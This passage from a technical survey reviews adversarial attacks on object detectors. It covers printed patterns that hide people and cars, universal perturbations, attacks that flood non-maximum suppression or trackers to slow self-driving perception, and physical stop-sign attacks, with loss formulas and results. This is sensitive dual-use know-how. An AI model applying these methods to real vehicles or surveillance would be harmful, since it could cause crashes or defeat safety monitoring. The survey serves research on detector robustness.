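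Here $s_i$ is the score of proposal $i$, $y$ is the score for background, $\mathcal{L}$ is the distance between the two, $d_i$ is the box's coordinates, and $\Delta d$ is a false set of coordinates. Multiplying the box term by $s_i$ makes a proposal with a score of 0.9 count nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1, so this loss needs no cut-off for positive proposals. Lowering $s_i$ also shrinks the whole box term, so minimising that term helps push the score down.

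The full objective adds losses for the second stage:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{\hat x}\big[L_{\text{rpn}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{reg}}\big]+L_{\text{tv}}(\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, and $\hat x$ ranges over training images of people with the pattern added. $L_{\text{cls}}$ encourages the classifier to choose a wrong label, $L_{\text{reg}}$ distorts the final boxes, and $L_{\text{tv}}$ keeps neighbouring pixels similar. The optimisation starts with the RPN loss alone and adds the others once few good proposals remain. A projection keeps the pattern close to an ordinary picture so that it could pass for a print on clothing. The training images also simulate changes in viewpoint and light (expectation over transformation) and, separately, the way cloth stretches and folds.

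Huang and colleagues first tested the patterns on computer-generated people in 20 virtual scenes. They counted how often the detector still labelled the person correctly with a confidence of at least 0.5. For a standing person wearing eight patterns, the VGG16 detector did so in 7% of images, down from 98% without patterns. The figure was 18% for patterns made with only the classification loss, and 66% for patterns made with all the losses but no simulated stretching. The corresponding figures for the ResNet-101 detector were 11%, 30% and 73%.

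Attacking the proposals and boxes as well as the labels therefore helps, but simulating the cloth helps far more. The classifier-only version leaves out both the RPN loss and the final box loss, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

They then attached the patterns to volunteers and photographed them in six poses. When people wore eight patterns, the VGG16 detector recognised them in 17 to 35% of photographs, depending on the pose, with the highest rate for raised hands. Ordinary pictures in the same places barely affected detection, so the prints were not simply hiding people. With three patterns, the detector still recognised a standing person two times out of three.

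In video of volunteers walking towards the camera, the detector found a person in 865 of 3,693 frames (23%). At that rate, a surveillance system that combines frames might still notice someone, especially if the detections are spread out.

The results on cars were similar. The detector recognised two patterned cars in 29 of 120 photographs and 120 of 453 video frames, but it recognised the cars in every photograph without the pattern. The photographs were taken from 8 to 12 metres away, at angles up to 45 degrees to either side. Greater distances and steeper angles weakened the attack on people. Huang and colleagues also report that dim light weakens it, but in their virtual scenes this holds only for the VGG16 detector. The ResNet-101 detector recognised a seated person wearing eight patterns in 49% of images in the darkest setting and 62% in the brightest.

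The published examples show people labelled as dogs and cars labelled as birds. In those cases the RPN must still have proposed a box covering the target, so the attack succeeded by fooling the classifier. Suppressed proposals may explain some of the remaining misses, but the success rate combines both outcomes.

Transfer tests on virtual walking figures also cast doubt on the RPN as the explanation. A pattern computed on the ResNet-101 detector reduced recognition by YOLOv2 from 100 to 38% and by YOLOv3 from 100 to 71%, though neither has an RPN. With the same pattern, recognition by the VGG16 detector was 10%, but with a pattern computed on VGG16, recognition by ResNet-101 was 78%. The shared RPN design would not easily explain why transfer works so much better in one direction.

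### One perturbation for many images

"Universal" has several meanings in this literature. It usually means that one perturbation works on many images, as TOG's universal perturbation does. Li and colleagues instead mean that an attack works on many detectors, although R-AP computes a new perturbation for each image. Huang and colleagues mean that one pattern is used for every member of a class, such as every person.

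*G-UAP* (2019) applies this third idea to the RPN. The attacker optimises a single perturbation over a collection of images until the RPN mistakes objects for background. Since background is the target for every proposal, the attacker doesn't need to assign wrong labels or count the objects in each picture. The paper reports success on three detectors and two datasets, with some transfer between models.

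A universal attack can also target the detector's final output. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) describes U-DOS, an algorithm that starts with a shared perturbation $v$ and goes through the training images one at a time. For each image $I_i$, it finds a small addition $v_i$ that makes the detector report nothing in $I_i+v+v_i$, then uses $v_i$ to update $v$. The original loss also raised the probability of the background class, but the 2021 study removed that term because some detectors don't output a background probability. The method can therefore be used on detectors with no proposal stage.

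*TransRPN*, a later attack on the RPN, aims for transfer to SSD and YOLO as well as to other backbones. SSD and YOLO have no RPN, so any such transfer has to come from similarities in the features that the detectors compute. Chow and colleagues describe an attack that uses this route directly. UEA trains a generator network to corrupt the backbone's features and uses the RPN's proposals only to decide where to concentrate the damage. (Attackers can also exploit an RPN with a patch that draws proposals to itself.)

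### Detectors without an RPN

In one-stage detectors, the closest equivalent of a proposal score is objectness, but many current models lack it. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) note in *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection* that YOLO versions up to YOLOv7 multiply an objectness score by the class score, while YOLOv8 and later versions predict only class scores and boxes. SSD has a background class instead of an objectness score.

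In YOLOv7, an attacker can lower the scores for every class by lowering a box's objectness. If a box has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.9, its final score is 0.81. Lowering the objectness to 0.3 keeps the final score at or below 0.3 for every class. YOLOv8 has no separate objectness score, so the loss has to cover every class to remove the box. If the attack only lowers the "person" score from 0.81 to 0.2, the detector may report a dog with a score of 0.6.

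R-AP can also harm transformer detectors. Jayasundara and colleagues cite results from the AFOG paper in which R-AP perturbations computed on another model lowered DETR's score on COCO from 42.1 to 24.7. DINO with a Swin-L backbone fell only from 56.8 to 49.5. The perturbations had a budget of 16 colour levels, twice the usual one. The DETR result shows that an attack aimed at an RPN can seriously harm a detector that doesn't have one, presumably because the attack also corrupts features that other detectors use.

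DETR uses object queries instead of region proposals. Their starting values are parameters fixed in training, so an attacker who controls only the image can't change them. But the image affects the queries through cross-attention, in which each query assigns weights to positions in the encoder's output and takes a weighted average, and an attacker can corrupt that output. The dispersion attack that Jayasundara and colleagues used against DETR targets only the last of its six encoder layers, which feeds the queries directly. This left an mAP of 0.97, compared with 7.36 when the attack targeted only the third layer. Targeting all six layers was no more effective, leaving an mAP of 1.03. Nazeri and colleagues instead used the losses of DETR's intermediate decoder layers in their attack.

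Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, used a patch on the object to interfere with both kinds of attention. In the encoder, their loss strengthens the attention between the patch and the rest of the object:

$$L_{\text{enc}}=-\sum_{j\in\text{patch}}\ \sum_{i\in\text{object}}a(x_j,x_i)$$

where $a(x_j,x_i)$ is the attention score between positions $j$ and $i$. The decoder presents a different obstacle. Each decoder layer adds what it reads from the image to the query it received, and Wang and colleagues found that the earlier query accounts for more and more of the result in later layers. A patch therefore loses influence as the decoder proceeds. Their second loss reduces the share that comes from the earlier query, so that the image, including the patch, counts for more. A third loss pushes the output towards "no object",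 the nearest counterpart to suppressing a proposal.

The patch was computed on DETR and tested on five related detectors. On the INRIA Person dataset, it reduced average precision for people by 57.7 points on average, compared with 39.3 for the next best method. Subtracting each detector's drop from its clean score gives about 6.5 for Conditional-DETR and about 46.5 for DINO, so the effect depends heavily on the target. On people in COCO images, the patch beat the next best method by only five points. The encoder loss contributed more than the decoder loss, which suggests that corrupting the object's features matters more than disrupting how the queries use them.

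DINO uses deformable attention, a form of sparse sampling that makes a single patch less effective. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam, 2025) overcomes this with two patches. One steers the sampling towards the other, which contains the harmful pattern. The attack reduced average precision on COCO to zero.

The physical evidence is much more limited. Wang and colleagues displayed their patch on a tablet, filmed it with a phone and showed frames in which Anchor-DETR and Deformable-DETR missed people, but they gave no detection rate. They also found that the result depended on lighting, viewing angle and the display medium.

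## Overloading duplicate removal: Daedalus and Phantom Sponges

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates only where boxes overlap. If an attack produces boxes that don't overlap, NMS keeps them all and the output fills with false objects. An attack can also produce so many boxes that comparing them delays the result, even when the result is correct.

### Boxes too small to overlap

*Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacked YOLOv3, which computes 10,647 candidate boxes for a 416 by 416 image. The perturbation raises the boxes' scores above the confidence threshold and shrinks the boxes.

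In the earlier example of a pedestrian with three candidate boxes, the box centres are at least 10 pixels apart. If the attack shrinks each box to 8 pixels wide around its own centre, none of them touch, and the detector reports three people.

The most direct loss would penalise the IoU of every pair of boxes, but 10,647 boxes form almost 57 million pairs. Wang and colleagues compared this loss with two cheaper ones and chose the cheapest:

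$$f_3=\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\left[(b_i\,p_i-1)^2+\left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $b_i$ is the objectness of box $i$, $p_i$ is its highest class probability, $w_i$ and $h_i$ are its width and height, and $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the image. The mean covers the boxes in the classes under attack. The first term pushes each score towards 1, and the second pushes each area towards zero. For a box of 100 by 200 pixels with a score of 0.5, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0.013, so the loss mainly favours higher scores unless the boxes are large.

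Computing one perturbation with the faster loss took 22 minutes on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, compared with 40 minutes for the pairwise loss. The faster loss also had the highest success rate, but that comparison is weak because each version of the attack used a different loss, and an attempt counted as successful if it reduced that loss by a chosen fraction of its starting value.

YOLOv3 output 812 boxes on 100 clean COCO images and 286,469 on the attacked versions, or about 2,900 per attacked image. The false-positive rate, the share of output boxes that are wrong, was at least 90% at the weakest setting and reached 99.9% at stronger ones. The mAP fell from 45–59% to 0–17.8%, and it was zero at all but the weakest settings.

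Wang and colleagues also varied the IoU limit of NMS from 0.5 to 0.95, which made little difference. A higher limit deletes fewer boxes, so they tested only more lenient versions of NMS. A limit below 0.5 would delete more boxes, but it would still keep those that don't overlap. Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, failed too. A filter that removed unusually small boxes also failed, presumably because enough of the false boxes were above its size limit.

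The perturbation doesn't transfer easily between backbones, so Wang and colleagues also computed one on YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet together. They found that 55% of 1,696 detection projects on GitHub used one of these three models and concluded that the combined perturbation could break all of those projects. They didn't run any of them, and a project that had retrained its model would have different weights.

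Wang and colleagues also optimised the pattern over video frames of the scene, with random changes in size, angle and position, and printed it as a poster. Indoors, the largest of three posters worked at distances of 0.2 to 1.8 metres and up to 19.5 degrees to either side. The smallest worked only up to 1.2 metres. They give no success rate within these ranges. Such short distances are more realistic for their demonstration, in which a camera identifies a laptop and a monitor for an automated inventory, than for a road.

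### Delay as the goal

In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) set out to slow the detector down while keeping its correct detections. They first tried sponge examples, an existing method that makes a network use more energy and time by activating more of its neurons. This failed on YOLO because ordinary images already activate most of its neurons. The network does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, so they attacked NMS, whose workload depends on the image.

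Their attack uses a universal perturbation that minimises

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{count}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{area}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{keep}},\qquad \lambda_3=1-\lambda_1$$

$$L_{\text{count}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,s_i\le T}(T-s_i),\qquad L_{\text{keep}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{o}\left[1-\max_{b}\mathrm{IoU}(o,b)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates, $s_i$ is the score of candidate $i$ for one chosen class, and $T=0.25$ is the confidence threshold. $L_{\text{count}}$ ignores boxes that already pass, so the attack doesn't spend any of its perturbation on raising a score from 0.3 to 0.9. $L_{\text{area}}$ is the mean area of the boxes that pass. In $L_{\text{keep}}$, each object $o$ that the detector found in the clean image is matched by the best-fitting box $b$ in the attacked one.

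The chosen class was "car". Concentrating the boxes in one class can increase the number of comparisons because some versions of NMS compare boxes only within a class. For 10,000 boxes, NMS may need about 50 million comparisons if they all belong to one class, but at most 620,000 if they are spread evenly over 80 classes.

Shapira and colleagues tested YOLOv5s, a small model, on driving images, using a machine with an Nvidia Quadro T1000:

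| Perturbation | Boxes entering NMS | Original objects still found | NMS time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100% | 2.2 ms |
| Balanced | 9,000 | 77% | 13 ms |
| Without $L_{\text{keep}}$ | 19,200 | 18% | 37.1 ms |

The model can produce at most 25,200 boxes for a 640 by 640 image, so the strongest version comes fairly close to the ceiling.

On video, the attack raised the total time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds and cut the frame rate from about 40 to 16 frames per second. Shapira and colleagues call this a 251% increase in time, but 2.5 times the original duration is an increase of about 150%. The video test used the strongest perturbation, which makes the detector miss most of the real objects. For the balanced version, they claim a 45% increase in time "without compromising the detection capabilities", although the detector misses nearly a quarter of the objects it found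 before.

A perturbation computed only on YOLOv5s didn't transfer to YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, which passed 10 and 5 boxes to NMS, fewer than for a clean image. A perturbation computed on all three models gave each of them more than 11,000 boxes. When Shapira and colleagues left YOLOv3 out, the attack failed on it. Their conclusion that an attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses therefore holds only if that model is among those used to compute the perturbation.

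### What the comparisons cost

In the worst case, NMS deletes nothing. It compares the first of $n$ boxes with the other $n-1$, the second with the remaining $n-2$, and so on:

$$(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

That makes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes, about 50 million for 10,000 and 318 million for 25,200. The growth is quadratic, not factorial as Shapira and colleagues describe it, because the comparisons in successive rounds are added, not multiplied.

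A graphics processor makes many comparisons at once, so NMS time at first grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons. In the table above, going from 80 to 19,200 boxes multiplies the possible comparisons by about 58,000, but the NMS time by only 17. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the time as roughly constant up to a number of boxes that depends on the processor, and quadratic beyond it.

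They also found that the number of boxes entering NMS matters far more than the number that survive. Common GPU software computes the IoU of every pair before it deletes anything, so shrinking the boxes to save them from deletion adds little delay. With $C$ boxes entering and $B$ surviving, their formula for the time is

$$T=s\,(C^2+BC)$$

where $s$ depends on the hardware. Since $B$ can't exceed $C$, survivors can at most double the time. Overload therefore drops the terms for area and overlap and only raises confidence scores, with extra weight on parts of the image that still have few boxes. It processed 16 images in about 3 minutes, whereas Daedalus took 145 minutes for 10.

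Chen and colleagues ran YOLOv5s on four Nvidia processors, including the Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras:

| Processor | Clean image | Attacked image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms | 10.0 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 11 ms | 62 ms | 5.6 |
| A10 | 14 ms | 52 ms | 3.7 |
| A100 | 16 ms | 54 ms | 3.4 |

The attack is most serious on the small device, where it cuts the detector's speed from more than 40 frames a second to about four. On the A100, the detector still processes 18 frames a second.

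The detector's design also limits the damage. Overload filled 8,313 of the 8,400 candidate slots in YOLOv8s, but 8,400 boxes need only a ninth as many comparisons as 25,200. Chen and colleagues didn't time this model.

A cap on the number of boxes entering NMS limits the delay directly. With a cap of 1,000, NMS needs at most 499,500 comparisons. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the position of the cap matters, because a cap on the boxes leaving NMS shortens the output but doesn't limit the work already done. However, a cap on the input normally keeps the boxes with the highest scores, so high-scoring false boxes can push out real objects, and the attacker then causes misses instead of delay. A time limit is no better for a car, since abandoning a frame also leaves the car without a result.

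The slowdowns reported for these attacks may not carry over to other systems. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-evaluation called EVADE, in which several NMS attacks lost most of their effect when the hardware, model format or numerical precision changed. The remaining delay was often short enough for the rest of the system to tolerate.

### Slowing the tracker instead

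A car or surveillance camera usually passes its detections to a tracker, which links boxes in successive frames into one track per moving object. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacks this stage because many detectors already cap the number of boxes they output.

A tracker compares each new detection with every stored track, and it keeps a lost track for some number of frames in case the object reappears. If the detector outputs at most 300 boxes and the tracker keeps lost tracks for 30 frames, an attacker who makes 300 new false objects appear in each frame could in principle build up 9,000 tracks. The tracker would then make 2.7 million comparisons per frame, while NMS on 300 boxes needs fewer than 45,000.

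In practice, a tracker accepts a new object only after it has appeared in several consecutive frames. SlowTrack therefore divides the image into regions and fills one region at a time with false boxes, moving to the next once the tracker accepts them. It returns to each region just before the tracker would delete the tracks there. The loss raises scores, shrinks boxes if the detector uses NMS, and matches returning boxes to their old tracks.

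SlowTrack raised the processing time per frame from about 21 milliseconds to 1,082 on a system that ran YOLOv5 and a simple tracker called SORT on an RTX 2080 Ti. A car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres in 1,082 milliseconds. On the same system, Overload reached 411 milliseconds and Phantom Sponges 199. Results on a Titan V and an RTX 3090 were similar.

Ma and colleagues then injected such delays directly into Baidu Apollo, a full self-driving system, in a simulator. Over two traffic scenarios and four trackers, the car crashed in 76 of 80 runs with SlowTrack's delays, 33 with Overload's and 16 with Phantom Sponges'. It never crashed without an attack. These runs show how dangerous delays of that length would be, but not whether an attacker could cause them on a road, because Apollo never processed an attacked scene.

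*SlowPerception* (2024) reports a physical version of the attack. In camera footage that simulated a car's view, the average delay was 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 tracks in memory. Tracking accounted for 99% of the delay and NMS for 1%.

NMS remains a target in other kinds of system. *CP-FREEZER* (2025) attacks vehicles that share sensor data by raising the score of every anchor while keeping the false boxes plausible enough to pass later checks. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) uses a backdoor to overload NMS in systems with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full frames.

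### Detectors without NMS

DETR, RT-DETR, YOLOv10 and, in its default mode, YOLO26 have no NMS to overload. YOLO26 is exposed if the export software switches it to the head that needs NMS.

In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues tested whether removing NMS also removes the delay. They attacked YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more recent small computer for vehicles and robots. The detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal at every attack strength, but more detections passed the confidence threshold and the tracker's workload increased.

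A universal perturbation of at most 8 colour levels made detection and tracking with the ByteTrack tracker take 1.47 times as long for YOLOv10, 1.18 times for YOLO26 and 1.09 times for RT-DETR. Every frame still met the 33-millisecond deadline for video at 30 frames a second. At 32 colour levels, YOLOv10 with ByteTrack took 6.9 times as long and missed the deadline in 62% of frames. With OC-SORT, a slower tracker, it took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

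Fixing the number of output boxes therefore keeps the detector's time constant but only caps the number the tracker receives. RT-DETR always computes 300 boxes, and on clean driving video about 23 of them passed the threshold. In one test the attack raised this to 65, which more than doubled the tracker's time. Total time rose by only 22% because the detector accounts for most of it.

Gu and colleagues also tried passing only the detector's ten highest-scoring boxes to the tracker. This cap reduced RT-DETR's slowdown from 8% to 1%, but it also discarded 58% of the detections on clean video. It kept 95% of YOLO26's clean detections, because YOLO26 reports fewer objects, but reduced the slowdown only from 17% to 10%. Gu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the cap and gives the false boxes higher scores than the real ones.

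## Printed stop signs: the dispute of 2017 and 2018

By 2017, Dense Adversary Generation had defeated Faster R-CNN with edited image files, but researchers disagreed about whether a printed pattern could do the same. Most of them tested stop signs, which are flat, easy to print and important to self-driving cars.

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues examined another group's signs in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. The signs came from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier classified it as a different sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. But the group had cropped each picture closely around the sign, so the classifier received only the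 sign.

Lu and colleagues ran the group's uncropped pictures and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues reported no detection rates because they considered the effect too strong to need statistics.

### Why a detector might be harder to fool

Lu and colleagues gave several reasons for the difference. A detector has to find the sign, and its boxes are rarely exact. The pattern's position within the box therefore varies slightly each time, and the pattern has to work in every position.

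Cropping also hides changes in scale. The classifier received every sign as an image of 32 by 32 pixels, so a near sign and a distant one looked much the same, except that the distant one had less detail. Nearly all of those 1,024 pixels showed the sign, and changing a few might be enough to confuse the classifier. Each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels and also uses the sign's surroundings, which the cropped pictures left out.

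Lu and colleagues claimed that there was "no evidence as of writing" that anyone could build a physical object that fools a detector. They did not claim that detectors were immune, and thought it more likely that a pattern could fool one occasionally, from the right position.

The October test supports this claim but is weak evidence of how hard detectors are to attack. The stickers were designed to fool a small sign classifier, so running them through YOLO and Faster R-CNN tested whether the attack transferred to very different models. An attacker with access to a detector's weights would instead compute the pattern on that detector.

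Lu's group had tried this in July. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), they computed perturbations using YOLO, printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The perturbation that worked best at 0.5 metres reduced YOLO's detection rate at that distance from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the rate was 28% for unaltered prints and 27% for altered ones, and the group concluded that the attack stops working as distance increases.

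However, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints from 1.5 metres, so an attack could not lower detection much further. Another pattern, computed on a classifier, worked better from further away, probably because it was coarser. It reduced recognition from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. More importantly, the group had optimised each perturbation for a single digital image, without simulating other distances.

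### Expectation over transformation

OpenAI answered the July paper within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. In *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), Athalye showed a picture of a cat with an ordinary perturbation that made a classifier label it a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by 0.2% undid the attack. He then optimised the perturbation over random sizes, angles and positions, and the new picture fooled the classifier throughout that range. This challenged the argument about distance, but the experiment didn't involve a detector.

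Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, describe the general method, expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered one and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants. Each $t$ is a transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change in brightness, drawn at random from a chosen range $T$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises visible change by measuring the distance $d$ after the transformation, as the camera would see it. At each step the attacker draws a new batch of transformations, averages their gradients and updates $x'$.

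The logarithm penalises patterns that fail badly in some views. Suppose pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from nearby and 0.01 from far away, while pattern B gives it 0.5 from both. The average logarithm is −2.31 for A and −0.69 for B, so B scores higher under EOT.

Athalye and colleagues also treated the rendering of a three-dimensional object as a transformation, which allowed them to optimise the colours on its surface. They printed a toy turtle and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, some other wrong object in 16 and a turtle in two. A printed baseball was classified as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. Making an attack work across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object.

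The turtle also bears on a theoretical doubt that Lu and colleagues raised in October. They found it puzzling that a network's errors would be consistent over a continuous range of distances and angles, and thought close cropping was the simpler explanation. EOT doesn't require the network to err this way in general, because the attacker searches for the rare pattern that does cause consistent errors.

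### A sign with an extreme pattern

In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry reported a physical attack of their own in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed stop signs as the camera approached and used frames from 12 of the videos to compute a pattern. They marked the sign's eight corners in each frame so that software could paste the pattern on at the right size and angle. The attack then minimised Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score, averaged over all frames. This resembles EOT, but with real camera positions instead of simulated ones.

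They made three patterns. When pasted into video frames, each hid the sign from Faster R-CNN more than 90% of the time. They then printed the patterns, stuck them on a real sign and drove past it. With either of the first two patterns, Faster R-CNN detected the sign about as often as an ordinary sign nearby. With the third, which was much more extreme, it detected the sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for the ordinary sign. The comparison probably understates the attack's effect, because the altered sign was larger (30 inches across, compared with 20).

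The attack worked much better in front of trees than against the sky. In front of trees, Faster R-CNN detected the third sign in 17% of frames and the ordinary one in 92%. Against the sky, the figures were 49% and 63%, and at close range it detected the altered sign in 48 of 51 frames. These figures support Lu and colleagues' suspicion that poor contrast with the trees had helped the attack.

The size of the change helped the attacker by making it harder to remove through resizing. Halving a frame's resolution and enlarging it again undid all ten of the faint, single-image perturbations, but had almost no effect on the third printed sign, which Faster R-CNN then detected in 72 frames instead of 78.

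Lu and colleagues also tried confining the pattern to a small region, as a sticker would, but this worked only occasionally. They concluded that a detector's search for bounding boxes acts as a natural defence.

### ShapeShifter

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, applied EOT to Faster R-CNN. Their attack covers the red part of the sign and leaves the white lettering alone, so that people can still read it. It minimises

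$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(F_{r_i}(M_t(x,x')),\,y^*\big)\right]+c\,\lVert x'-x_o\rVert_2^2$$

where $x_o$ is the original sign and $x'$ the altered one. $M_t(x,x')$ pastes the altered sign into a background photograph $x$ after a random change of size, angle and position. The region proposal network finds $m$ proposals $r_1,\dots,r_m$ in the result, and $F_{r_i}$ is the classifier's output for proposal $r_i$. The loss $L$ measures how far that output is from the wrong label $y^*$. Because the attack averages the loss over the proposals, it works on many overlapping boxes at once.

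As with Dense Adversary Generation, changing the image also changes the proposals, and NMS gives no useful gradient. ShapeShifter handles this by repeating four steps:

1. Run the region proposal network on the current image and keep the proposals that survive NMS.
2. Treat the coordinates of these boxes as fixed numbers.
3. Compute the gradient of the classification loss within them and change the sign slightly.
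4. Discard the boxes and start again with the new image.

The gradient in step 3 is only approximate, since it doesn't account for how changing the sign also moves the boxes. The error can't build up much because the next step begins with new proposals.

Chen and colleagues printed three signs, one designed to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball, and an untargeted sign designed to be detected as anything but a stop sign. Indoors, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side, and ignored detections with a confidence below 30%. Faster R-CNN labelled the first sign "person" in 13 of the 15 photographs (87%) and detected nothing in one more, so it missed or mislabelled the stop sign in 14 (93%).

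The sports-ball sign received its intended label in only 40% of the photographs, though it too went unrecognised as a stop sign in 93%. The untargeted sign went unrecognised in 73%. From an angle of 60 degrees, Faster R-CNN recognised all three as stop signs, which Chen and colleagues attribute to not having simulated such steep angles.

They also made fainter versions, with a higher value of $c$. The fainter "person" sign succeeded in only 13% of the photographs. Like the first two patterns from Lu's group, this result suggests that a physical attack on a detector needs a conspicuous change.

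For the road test, they put each sign next to a real stop sign in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 60 metres away, at 8 to 24 km/h. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame, so distance and light can't explain its failures on the altered ones:

| Altered sign | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
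| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

This is much stronger evidence than the December results. The untargeted sign was the least effective indoors, but on the road the detector missed it almost every time. However, the paper reports only one drive for each sign, and successive video frames are very similar, so 405 frames amount to far fewer than 405 independent tests.

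### Hiding a sign from every box of YOLOv2

The group behind the original stickers was also working on detectors at the time. In December 2017 it published *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, which showed that YOLO failed to detect a stickered sign until the camera came close. The note did not include the algorithm, and Chen and colleagues criticised the omission. Eykholt and colleagues described the algorithm in their 2018 paper on physical adversarial examples for object detectors.

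The method extends their earlier attack on classifiers, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). For a disappearance attack, it minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)+\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{s,b}\,P_{\text{stop}}(s,b;\,x+\delta)\Big]$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern and $x$ is a scene containing the sign. The last term is the highest stop-sign probability in any box $b$ of any grid cell $s$.

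The expectation covers many scenes, as in EOT. For the classifier attack, Eykholt and colleagues had combined photographs of real signs with simulated changes, because they thought simulation alone could miss physical effects. This was not enough for detectors, since early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the image. The group therefore also placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation.

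The non-printability score, NPS, comes from an earlier attack on face recognition that used printed spectacle frames. It adds up a penalty for each colour $\hat p$ in the pattern:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\ \prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern, and $P$ is the set that the printer can reproduce. Suppose a printer had only two shades of grey, 0.2 and 0.8. A pattern colour of 0.5 would have a penalty of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a colour of 0.7 would have a penalty of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and a colour of 0.8 would have none. Lowering the penalty therefore moves each colour towards one that the printer can produce.

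Total variation, TV, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}|\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j}|+|\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j}|$$

The total variation term, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, replaces a term in the original RP2 that limited the overall size of the change. A row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has the same overall size as a row with 0, 0, 1, 1, but its total variation is 3 rather than 1. From a distance, a camera blurs the first row into a uniform grey, while the second may still appear as a dark half and a light half. Eykholt and colleagues found that the smoother patterns worked from further away.

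The two attacks tested were a poster that covers the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, one above and one below the lettering. The table shows the percentage of video frames in which the detector found no stop sign. The attacks were designed against YOLOv2, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well they transfer to another detector.

| Attack | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
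|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The sticker results contradict the finding by Lu's group that small patterns rarely work. The two groups attacked different detectors, which may explain some of the difference.

It is hard to say what these percentages would mean for a car. YOLOv2 still found the poster-covered sign in 59 of 215 outdoor frames, and a system that reacts to a few detections might stop. Eykholt and colleagues think a real system would follow the majority of frames, but they tested only the detector, and tests on production cars came later. Unlike ShapeShifter's drive, their recordings left out the distances at which a car would have to react. They began only 9 metres from the sign, which a car at 50 km/h covers in two thirds of a second, far too little time to stop.

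Eykholt and colleagues also tried a creation attack, with a sticker that YOLOv2 reports as a stop sign. The optimisation first raises the confidence of a box to 0.2 and then raises the stop-sign probability within it. At a probability of 0.5, the product reaches 0.1, the threshold they used. (Read literally, the printed formula drops the class probability once the box passes 0.2, so their code presumably followed the description instead.)

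They put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 3 metres. YOLOv2 detected stop signs in 25 to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. They called these results preliminary because the attack was sensitive to the size of the sticker, its surroundings and the movement of the camera.

### Two different results on transfer

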